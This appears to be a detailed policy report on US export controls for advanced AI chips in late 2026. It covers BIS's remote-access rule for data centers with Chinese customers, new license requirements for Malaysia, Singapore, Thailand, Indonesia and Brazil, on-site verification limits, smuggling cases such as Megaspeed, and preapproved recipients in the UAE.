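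**Linked data centers.** An operator cannot avoid the limit on total processing performance (TPP) simply by dividing its servers among sites, because data centers count as one if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them so that they work as a single pool, whether the connection is physical or digital. For example, 60 eight-chip H100 servers in Johor and 60 in Jakarta have a TPP of about 7.6 million each, below the limit, but 15.2 million if the operator runs them as one system. An outsider would have trouble telling whether the two sites run as one system, because almost any two data centers have some network connection.

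The words "to or for" extend the rule to Chinese companies that never sign a contract with the data center. For example, an intermediary might rent 1,000 chips in Malaysia and sublet them to a company in Beijing. In its explanation of the rule, BIS also included customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company, help to train them, or provide models to it. Read literally, this could cover a Singaporean start-up with a Chinese bank among its clients. The supplier must have reason to know of the arrangement, but the EAR's definition of knowledge includes deliberate ignorance.

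A supplier must collect the data center's records of its customer checks and be able to produce them for BIS. Katten and Holland & Knight both take the strict view that, if the data center refuses, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. According to The National Law Review (2026), the supplier must also tell the recipient that a later switch to restricted use needs BIS's authorization, so an operator that takes on a large Chinese client a year after delivery can't claim it wasn't told. BIS can also notify a supplier directly that a particular shipment needs a license.

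Computing power that a customer uses exclusively for commercial recommendation software needs no license if someone files an online report with BIS. Such software ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content to users. The exemption might be valuable for a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on this software. The same chips can also train a language model, so compliance depends on what the customer does with them each day.

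Data centers that were already providing access above the limit have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future supplies. Shipments already in transit on November 19 had 30 days to arrive under the old rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

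Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in a Texas data center without falling under the rule, because nobody has exported the chips.

### What an officer could check

An export control officer who visits a data center to verify compliance with section 744.24 would need to see mostly paper and files.

| Record | What it could show | What could stay hidden |
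|---|---|---|
| Customer contracts and invoices | Who rents, how many chips and for how long | A reseller's own customers; unwritten agreements |
| Ownership records | Registered shareholders and directors of each customer | People who act for someone else; control through loans |
| Usage logs | Which accounts ran on which chips, when, and from what network addresses | Who is behind an account; entries the operator removed |
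| Electricity and network records | Whether the chips are as busy as the contracts imply | Whom they are working for |

Invoices and logs go back months, while a count of servers only describes the day of the visit. A dishonest operator would also have to falsify all of these records consistently. An officer could pick the largest customer in the contracts, look up its chip-hours in the logs, and compare the resulting bill with the payment in the bank statement. If a Singaporean company with five employees was paying for 800 H100s, the officer would have good reason to ask who its clients were.

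The officer could ask, but the data center might not know, and the Singaporean company would have no obligation to answer a visitor to someone else's building. Many cloud companies also rent out whole machines on which the customer installs its own software. The operator can then see that the chips are busy but not what they are computing, so it could not confirm that a customer was running only a recommender system. Network addresses are weak evidence too, since a user in Beijing can connect through a server in Tokyo, and engineers can carry training data to the data center on hard drives.

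Ownership records have a similar weakness, as Megaspeed shows. Its business filings list two officers, both Singapore citizens, and The Straits Times reports that Alice Huang was managing director from March to November 2023. Yet US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left only that August. A supplier that checked the register in 2024 would not have found her listed among the current managers. The filings show Apex's security interest in Speedmatrix, but a supplier would still have had to decide whether a lender with a claim on the whole business controlled it. Holland & Knight notes that the rule seems to require suppliers to consider control as well as ownership, which would make such judgments unavoidable.

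The records may also be split among several companies. In guidance for an approval program it has since abolished, BIS acknowledged that different companies may own a data center, guard it, own the servers, manage access to them and use the computing power. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix rents space in other companies' data centers, and Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary works from the office of one data center company and rents space from another. An officer who visited the landlord could learn how much electricity the tenant used, but the tenant would have the customer contracts.

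BIS has more power over the supplier. It can demand the file that Nvidia or a server maker compiled before shipping, as its investigators did with Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and it can punish a supplier that has no file. Such files could also help host governments. On November 30, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its records of customer checks. But the files consist largely of what the data center told the supplier, so investigators will catch a careless operator more easily than a lying one unless they can compare the files with bank records or a former employee's account.

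### The objections of operators and their lawyers

Much of the legal criticism concerns whether BIS may control a service at all. WilmerHale points out that the rule departs from BIS's older advice on rented computers. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS answers that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls. The text does attach the license to hardware, which BIS plainly may regulate. BIS's argument is strongest when a supplier is about to ship new chips and weakest when a foreign operator already has the chips and changes only its customers.

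Operators have a more immediate worry about past conduct, because BIS now says that its 2023 restriction always covered data centers used mainly by a Chinese company. It advises anyone in violation to disclose it voluntarily. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules this as a prohibition that companies discover three years after it began. An operator with one dominant Chinese client must apply for a license by February to keep serving it, but the application would show BIS what the agency now regards as an old violation. Some operators may prefer to drop the client quietly. That would achieve what BIS wants for the future, but BIS would learn less about past conduct.

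Others object to the delays. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and says that lenders will wait if nobody can tell them when the chips will arrive. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, he said that operators with Chinese-owned customers would be hit hardest. Companies that own their chips also have a grievance against American competitors, which need no license to bring chips into the five newly controlled countries if they report their shipments. But that exemption does not cover section 744.24, so on a plain reading an American cloud company in Malaysia also needs a license to add chips for large Chinese customers.

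The rule does not ban the business. BIS will consider applications case by case, small Chinese customers need no license, and companies in the region can still rent from American providers. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research center, told CNA that better oversight could make Southeast Asia more attractive to investors in the medium and long run. She may be right about Singapore, which competes on its reputation for reliability, but her argument is less persuasive for a Malaysian operator that built its data halls for Chinese tenants and would have to find others.

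How BIS handles the first large applications will matter more than these general arguments. One may come from the operator of A201, a Malaysian data center due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, which would be far above the limit. The New York Times reported that the center is expected to supply a Chinese technology giant, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The newspaper also reported that the operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick once led and his sons now run, and that Lutnick had allegedly tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales. If the operator applies, officials who answer to Lutnick will handle the application, although the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review it.

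## License requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Megaspeed built its business while sellers could send advanced AI chips to Singapore and Malaysia without a license, unless the buyer belonged to a Chinese group or the seller knew the chips were going on to China. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a license for almost every buyer in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS had nearly imposed such a requirement in 2025, but it dropped the rule days before exporters had to comply and took 18 months to replace it.

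### From the headquarters requirement to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, mainly covered shipments to China, so a Chinese company could order chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The headquarters requirement of November 2023 ended this. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists this worldwide requirement among measures against circumvention. BIS also extended the destination requirement to more countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, but not to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

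Nothing therefore changed for a Malaysian-owned buyer. The headquarters requirement also left the seller to find out who was behind a local company. Prosecutors say smugglers were already arranging orders through Southeast Asian buyers in October 2023.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have closed this gap by requiring a license for advanced AI chips everywhere and then relaxing the requirement for some countries. Its aim was to keep the chips from hostile users while supplying countries that accepted security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Eighteen close partners would have had nearly free access. Most other countries, including all five, fell into a middle tier with a cap of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders and purchases by data center operators that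 BIS had approved in advance would not have counted toward the cap. Company-1, the buyer in the New York smuggling case, spent enough in 2024 and 2025 for roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips, so one customer could have used up a country's allowance for three years.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Industry and allied governments protested, as Morrison Foerster recounts, and that month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. BIS promised a replacement, but the unenforced requirement stayed in the EAR until November 2026.

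Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* attributes the growth of data centers in places like Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power, to this gap. The caps would probably have slowed the largest independent operators. But Megaspeed grew mostly before the AI Diffusion Rule existed, so the gap cannot explain all of the growth.

The table shows what a seller with no reason to suspect diversion needed in order to ship an H100 to two kinds of buyer in Malaysia.

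| Period | Malaysian-owned data center | Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 16, 2023 | No license | Generally no license |
| November 17, 2023 to May 14, 2025 | No license | License |
| May 15, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | License on paper, which BIS did not enforce | License, though some exporters doubted it |
| Since November 19, 2026 | License, with case-by-case review | License, with a presumption of denial |

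### Two readings of the May 2026 guidance

Exporters had doubts about Chinese subsidiaries because of how BIS had redrafted its rules. In 2023 the headquarters requirement, in section 744.23 of the EAR, covered both the strongest chips (paragraph 3A090.a) and a weaker group (3A090.b). The AI Diffusion Rule moved only the part about the strongest chips to section 742.6 and merged it into the worldwide requirement that BIS later declined to enforce. If that part had lapsed, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company would, oddly, have needed a license for a weaker chip but not for an H100.

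BIS rejected this interpretation in its guidance of May 31, 2026, explaining that its 2025 announcement concerned only requirements introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule, and that this requirement dated from 2023. A BIS spokesperson told reporters the same (Quartz, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* concludes that the pause was narrower than some in the industry may have assumed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on BIS, saying the guidance closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

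BIS's critics read the guidance as an admission by BIS of a gap in enforcement. They argue that BIS would not have needed to confirm a two-year-old requirement if exporters had been following it and BIS had been visibly enforcing it. The text gives this view some support. BIS acknowledged that it had recently been asked whether the requirement was still in force, a year after the announcement that caused the confusion. It also told honest data center operators that they could keep using their chips for now, and it pointed companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. Both steps would make sense if BIS suspected that some Chinese subsidiaries had received chips without a license.

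BIS probably has the better legal argument, since it never announced the end of the 2023 requirement and its reading avoids the odd result for weaker chips. But the critics have a good practical point, because a seller that misunderstood the rules in June 2025 could have shipped H100s to a Chinese-owned data center in Johor for almost a year before BIS corrected it. The guidance gives no estimate of how many chips were shipped this way, and BIS may not know, because a seller that thought it needed no license would not have applied for one.

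### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new requirement covers shipments of advanced AI chips and servers to the five countries, and transfers within them, regardless of their intended use. BIS justifies it by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which it elsewhere calls "unacceptable". The public evidence for that finding varies by country. The main smuggling prosecutions involve Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, and an Indonesian official has alleged that much of Megaspeed's hardware went from Indonesia to China. None of these cases involves Brazil. Brazil may have been included partly because TikTok, whose owner is the Chinese company ByteDance, has announced a large data center in the state of Ceará.

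BIS will review applications case by case, considering how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. A company's chances therefore depend partly on its government, as they did when BIS set deadlines for end-use checks in China in 2022. The standard is stricter than the one for many countries that needed licenses earlier. BIS presumes approval for destinations in Groups D:1 and D:4, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. On paper, a buyer in Singapore now faces a stricter standard than one in Kazakhstan, which is in Group D:1.

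Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the license requirement, but the seller must send BIS a report with detailed product information. According to Katten, the report is due on the first business day of the month after the transaction, so BIS may not learn of a December 1 shipment until early January. In the New York case, servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China in about three weeks.

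The exemption makes some sense for enforcement, because US courts can reach an American parent company's assets and managers. But American-owned companies can also smuggle chips, as the Texas and Florida cases suggest. An American front company could order servers for a supposed branch in Malaysia, and BIS would learn of the order only from a report after delivery. Selling the servers to a Malaysian buyer would then require a separate license, but a smuggler would be unlikely to apply for one.

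The Secretary of Commerce can extend the license requirements to more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. It could put the people and companies involved on the Entity List. These threats target governments, which the end-use checks and prosecutions of recent years could not reach.

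### What a license adds to verification

Under the old rules, a Taiwanese factory could sell 200 servers to a Malaysian-owned company without telling BIS. Now the seller must apply for a license, identify the purchaser, the end user and any companies handling the goods in transit, and state the quantity, value and intended use. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, an opinion piece by a PwC customs specialist, points out that buyers must disclose what happens to the products downstream and who will use their computing power, information they may not have.

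BIS can do a pre-license check when it has a named end user. It can ask an export control officer in Singapore to visit the site in Malaysia before anything ships, and the time the check takes does not count toward the deadlines for deciding the application. The visit takes place while the buyer still wants the license and BIS can still refuse it. In the New York case, by contrast, BIS inspected Company-1 about seven months after the largest alleged shipments.

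A license can also carry conditions, such as a fixed installation address, a ban on resale or a duty to admit inspectors. Inspectors can then compare the site with the license. If a license requires 200 servers to be installed in a building in Johor and an inspector finds 150, the operator has to explain the difference. Without a license, a Malaysian company could say that it had sold the other 50 to a local customer, and until November 2026 that sale might have been lawful. Now the resale needs a license too, even within Malaysia.

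Licensing also makes violations easier to prove. Previously, the government had to show that a seller knew, or should have known, that servers for a Thai company were going to China. Shipping to Thailand without a license is now a violation in itself. False statements on the application are a separate offense.

A license requirement would also let BIS compare the names, addresses and intermediaries on applications for orders placed with different companies. In the Atlanta case, Supermicro and Nvidia could connect the two Thai orders because both came to them. If the second had gone to a different server maker, its staff might not have known about the first.

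These advantages depend on BIS examining the applications. Reporters who visited the addresses of two Chinese companies that BIS had cleared to buy H200s found empty offices, so a license requirement does not guarantee a check. Nor does it stop determined fraud after delivery. One US indictment alleges that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummy machines, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). An inspector comparing those labels with BIS's records would have found that the serial numbers on the dummy machines matched.

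### Singapore's offer of access

Singapore responded quickly. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that his government could facilitate US checks on companies in Singapore, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The same day, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, met BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on arrangements that would let Singaporean users keep access to American technology.

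Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it will act against companies that use the country to evade them or that break its own laws. US officials can therefore expect help with visits, but not with prosecuting breaches of American rules.

Wong argued that the sales figures exaggerate Singapore's role. Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, and most of the rest never enter the country. The accounts of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary show revenue of $104 billion for 2025, according to a Financial Times report carried in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. That is nearly half of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, but it includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

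Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $130 billion, and even 1 percent of that would buy roughly 2,600 to 4,300 eight-chip servers. Checking them is manageable, though, because they are in a small country whose government says it tracks how data centers use them. A few visits with good serial number lists could test that claim.

Servers that Singaporean companies bought and sent elsewhere are a harder problem, because inspecting data centers in Singapore will not find them. The buyers' contracts, invoices and bank records are in Singapore, however, and could show where the servers went. Access to those records would probably be more useful to BIS than access to the data centers. Singapore may want US records in return, since it complained of getting little help during its Megaspeed inquiry.

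### Malaysia's permits

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore in controlling chips leaving its territory. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or ship them through the country. Earlier that month, the press had reported that the Commerce Department was drafting limits on shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The ministry relied on Malaysia's export control law, the Strategic Trade Act, which requires a company to notify the government at least 30 days before shipping an item that is not on the control list if it knows or suspects that someone will misuse the item. The ministry was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

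The new US license creates a record of servers entering Malaysia, and the permit gives Malaysian authorities a reason to stop them on the way out. Sending a server on to Shanghai then breaks both Malaysian and American law, and Malaysia can prosecute people whom US agents cannot arrest.

If Gigabyte's account of the rack that ended up in Shanghai is right, the rack reached Malaysia several months after the permit requirement began, and the requirement has already failed at least once. Either the ministry approved the export, which seems unlikely, or someone moved the rack without a permit. To stop it, Malaysian customs officers would have had to recognize the rack in a shipment that probably had false papers. The requirement also does not cover Chinese companies that rent servers that stay in Johor.

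Since the November rule, the ministry has focused on getting information. The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the US restrictions. Later that month he asked for the names of Nvidia's Malaysian buyers, which suggests that the ministry does not have a full list of who owns these chips. Each US license application will now identify some of the owners, so BIS could help Malaysia by sharing that information, though US law normally keeps licensing records confidential.

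### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand and Indonesia are not known to have offered anything like Singapore's access or Malaysia's permits, and their laws give them less to offer. CNA quotes Maria Monica Wihardja, the Singapore-based researcher, as saying that Thailand has not fully implemented its export control framework and that Indonesia has no dedicated one. Indonesia relies on customs and trade laws written for other purposes, so a company may be able to reexport an imported server without clear legal consequences.

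This could hurt honest buyers in both countries, because BIS will consider the strength of national controls when it reviews their applications. A Thai university with good records may have a harder time getting a license than a similar university in Singapore. That is unfair to the university, but there is a practical reason for it, because a government without a working export control law has little power to seize servers at the port.

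Law enforcement can still cooperate without such a law, as the Indonesian police did when they searched the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary for the FBI. Cooperation may be more awkward for the Thai government, because it would have to help investigate the company that Bloomberg linked to the New York case, which reportedly had a key role in Thailand's national AI effort.

Brazil has drawn much less comment. It belongs to the international groups that coordinate controls on nuclear and missile technology, so it has more experience with export licensing than Indonesia. BIS may find license applications for Brazil easier to approve, or it may have a specific concern there that it has not made public.

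### The effects on trade

Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report on November 26 that The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) summarizes. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Nvidia declined to comment, and Singapore's government has noted that the reports are unconfirmed. Some halt was to be expected, since most new shipments have required a license since November 19 and BIS could not issue licenses immediately. It is less clear whether Nvidia is also holding back orders from American-owned buyers, whose orders require only a report, not a license.

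An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" for the separate license covering data centers with large Chinese customers, and that nobody knew how to apply for it. Sellers who want to ship to Malaysia can use BIS's ordinary application system, but they don't yet know what evidence BIS will accept.

The early market reaction is hard to attribute to either requirement alone. Lenders stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, but the data center control is the more likely cause because Aolani planned to rent its chips to ByteDance. NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that shares in two Malaysian data center builders fell nearly 20 percent the day after the announcement, and cites an analyst who said an earlier US chip rule had delayed project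 awards by six to seven months. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion in data center investment since 2021, so a similar delay would affect many more companies than the few suspected of diversion.

The cost of a license requirement to an operator depends mostly on how long BIS takes. Suppose a Malaysian company with only local customers has ordered 1,000 H100s and could rent out each one for $2 an hour. If it waits six months for a license, it loses about $8.8 million in revenue, or 14 to 23 percent of what the servers cost. A four-week wait would cost about $1.3 million. Wealthy operators could absorb either loss, but a small company that has borrowed to build its data hall might not survive the longer wait.

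Some customers can easily rent computing power from American cloud providers instead of buying chips. Matthias Hendrichs, the Singapore-based adviser, told CNA that companies renting this way would notice little. He expects the rule to hit traders, telecom companies, research institutes and national AI projects harder, because they want to own their chips. The rule may move computing power from local owners to American ones without reducing the total much. That would make verification easier, since there would be fewer owners and BIS could reach their parent companies.

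Wong expects Singapore to lose some transshipment trade but has called the loss manageable. Thailand may have more to lose than its low profile suggests. It drew $9 billion in data center investment in the first three quarters of 2025, more than twice Malaysia's total, according to United Nations figures that CNA cites.

### What BIS could still change

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, because the 60th day after publication is a federal holiday. Companies must comply in the meantime (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026).

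The most important open question is probably which criteria BIS will apply to countries. It will weigh a government's cooperation, but companies and governments can't yet tell whether that means admitting inspectors, sharing customs data, prosecuting smugglers or adopting American controls as national law. Singapore has offered to admit inspectors but has refused to adopt the American controls as its own law. BIS has described how it will add countries to the list, but the summaries by A&O Shearman and Katten mention no procedure for removing one. A government that doesn't know how to get off the list has less reason to pass an unpopular law.

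The exemption for American buyers could also change. President Trump has recently commented on possible limits on data centers that US companies operate abroad, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear what policy might follow. If he restricted those data centers, customers in the region would lose the alternative that Hendrichs described.

The administration is divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher controls, and Trump defended Lutnick on November 16, saying he had tried to avoid damaging relations with China, according to Anews. Officials under Lutnick, who did not write the rule, will decide how much evidence an applicant must supply and how often to carry out on-site checks. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, suggested that the rule could also give Trump leverage with Beijing. If so, Trump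 could loosen it in a deal with China, regardless of what Malaysia or Singapore had done to satisfy BIS.

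## The Gulf states and approved data centers

The November 2026 rule treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differently from Malaysia or Singapore. Sellers need a license to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE unless everyone who will receive and use the chips is on a list of parties the US government has already approved. BIS examines each buyer once instead of checking every shipment, and then has to rely on audits to find out whether the buyer keeps its promises. BIS created such a program for data centers in 2024 and abolished it in the November rule. The UAE list keeps that program's advance approval but little of its auditing.

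### One approval for a whole data center

Since 2007 BIS has named some foreign companies as validated end users, which can receive specified goods without a license for each shipment. Crosby and López-Casero's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes how BIS extended this program to data centers on September 30, 2024. Under BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a data center operator in a country such as the UAE could apply for a single approval, and its suppliers could then keep shipping to it without further applications. An applicant had to show BIS:

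- how it protected its buildings and its network
- who its current and expected customers were, and what records it kept on them
- how it managed risks in its supply chain
- how it would comply with US export controls
- that it would admit US officials for on-site reviews

The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

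These requirements addressed problems that officers have faced elsewhere. An operator that had agreed to reviews in advance could not turn inspectors away without risking all its future supplies. Customer records would have helped officers check who was using the chips remotely. Approval also required a unanimous vote by a committee from several departments, including Defense and State, so any one department could block it without having to appeal.

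Such an approval can go out of date, as one did under the original program. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was among the first five companies that BIS approved in October 2007, but in December 2020 BIS put it on the Entity List over suspected links to the Chinese military. GAO had warned in 2008 that BIS had no specific agreement with Beijing for visiting the approved companies. A company's consent to a visit is of little use if its government can overrule it, which may be why BIS asked for assurances from host governments in 2024.

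### Two kinds of approval and no known recipients

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the program in two. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the United States and certain close partners could become "universal" validated end users, with a single authorization to build data centers around the world. They could place at most 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the group of close partners. Companies from most other countries could become "national" validated end users, but each approval covered one country and was capped at about 5 billion TPP through 2027. That is about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the total allowed for all ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country.

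The standards became more detailed. Guidelines reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required applicants to show a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards at large data centers, or a credible plan to meet them. Applicants also had to show that they respected human rights or had a plan to do so. The baseline security obligations were due to start on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule eight months earlier.

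No approval under either version of the program became public. Operators had little reason to go through such a demanding review after BIS promised to replace the rule, and the largest Gulf buyers were seeking chips through talks between governments. Holland & Knight and Katten report that the November 2026 rule ended the program, so nobody knows whether BIS could have carried out the audits.

### Licenses for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

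In the meantime, chips for the Gulf needed ordinary licenses. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to Country Group D:4, which includes Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and their Gulf neighbors. BIS puts countries in that group because of concerns about missile technology, so the requirement did not depend on any finding that a Gulf state had diverted chips.

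The best-known Gulf applicant was G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2024 the chairman of a House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List because of alleged ties to Chinese companies. G42 rejected the allegations and said it was removing Chinese hardware from its systems. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an arrangement that the US and UAE governments supported.

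During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the main project, a 1-gigawatt data center within a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. One gigawatt could power roughly 7,000 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, or about 500,000 chips, before allowing for cooling.

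Saudi Arabia launched its own state-backed AI company, Humain, that same month, and Nvidia said it would supply Humain with an initial 18,000 Blackwell chips. The American and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025. For both countries, BIS still had to license the chips. The main approvals known from company and government announcements are these:

| When | Recipient | Quantity | Conditions made public |
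|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Cybersecurity and national security conditions, without details |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Updated safeguards, without details |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips | Security and reporting requirements overseen by BIS |
| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips | The same as for G42 |

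The quantities are easier to compare in TPP. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and a Blackwell chip about 40,000. If Microsoft used TPP for its conversion, its two approvals total about 410 million, compared with 1.4 billion for G42. BIS would then have licensed over three times as much computing power for G42, whose past ties had worried Congress, as for Microsoft. But Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had also licensed several billion dollars' worth of chips for other American-run projects in the UAE, so American companies may still have had the larger share.

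The public conditions are too vague for an outsider to judge. When G42 announced the May 2025 project, it said that only American cloud companies and approved providers would have access to its computing power, and that the two governments would jointly regulate access. No published document explains how. Bloomberg linked the October licenses to Emirati promises to invest in the United States. That condition helps American industry but provides no information about where the chips are.

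### The list of July 2026

The UAE soon got better terms. BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 10, moved the country from Group D:4 to Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the rule also eased exports of military equipment and commercial satellites, and linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran.

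Moving the UAE out of Group D:4 would have ended the license requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted approved recipients. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that, for the strongest chips, BIS relied on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it was not enforcing for most other countries. The November rule deleted that worldwide requirement, so BIS had to give the UAE its own. According to Holland & Knight, the new requirement has an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. The July list named these:

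| Approved party | Limits on the approval |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies and the agencies' contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Includes their subsidiaries; no expiration date |

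A factory in Taiwan needs no license to ship servers to Microsoft's data center in Abu Dhabi for Microsoft's own use. It does need one if the buyer is an Emirati bank, or if Microsoft receives the servers but an unlisted local company will operate some of them as an end user. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the exporter has to check the ultimate consignee and every end user, not only the purchaser.

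The preapproval requirement applies to whoever finally receives and uses the chips, so an unlisted distributor or freight forwarder can apparently take part. Some of the alleged diversion in Southeast Asia happened between the seller and the declared user. An exporter to the UAE still has to look out for red flags, but there is no license application to show BIS the names of the intermediaries. People who rent computing power probably need not be on the list either, because BIS has traditionally treated the operator rather than the renter as the recipient of the hardware.

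The approval does not override the controls on Chinese companies. Chips for a Chinese-owned group need a license even if they go through Core42, and so do chips for a data center that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. But that limit, about 300 Blackwell chips, is less than 1 percent of the 35,000 that G42 could buy under its 2025 license. BIS could notice a breach of that size only if the operator's customer records were accurate to within 1 percent of its capacity.

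A company that is not on the list can apply to join by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, a written answer on how the rules apply to it. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy have no formal part in this decision under the rule, although both can review an ordinary license application. The rule also doesn't require the customer lists, supply-chain plans or consent to inspections that the data center program did. BIS may ask for such information, but the rule doesn't specify how much.

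### Who inspects, and what BIS receives

Advance approval reduces paperwork, but it means inspectors have no license to compare with the site. The approval list is little help, because its address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved".

In the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, a seller must report its shipments to American-owned buyers by the following month. The July rule set no such duty for the UAE, so BIS would normally receive no record of servers shipped there directly from Taiwan. It can request records from Nvidia or the server maker if it knows enough about a shipment to ask. The license conditions for chips that G42 received before July should still apply, so the same data center may hold some chips with reporting duties and others without.

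BIS can still conduct post-shipment verifications if the company and the Emirati government cooperate. BIS notes in the July rule that it has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to watch for illicit procurement. The officer is based in Dubai, less than two hours' drive from Abu Dhabi, so repeat visits to the planned cluster would be cheap. Visiting Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia requires a trip abroad and the Saudi government's help.

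Workload is a bigger constraint than distance. If the officers posted overseas carried out all of BIS's end-use checks, each would average about ten a month, covering every kind of controlled goods. The UAE is also a shipping hub, and BIS has long worried about aircraft parts and electronics moving through it to Iran and Russia. The officer may therefore consider a Microsoft data center a lower priority than a trading company that nobody has visited. BIS has not published a schedule or results of visits to Gulf data centers, so it is unclear whether anyone has inspected the chips licensed since 2025.

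Inspectors cannot assume that approved companies will report their own problems. An American cloud company has compliance staff and a reputation to protect, but it also wants to keep its approval. Senior managers can also overrule compliance staff, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro. An independent auditor, paid by the operator but answering to BIS, would reduce this conflict of interest, but the July rule does not require one.

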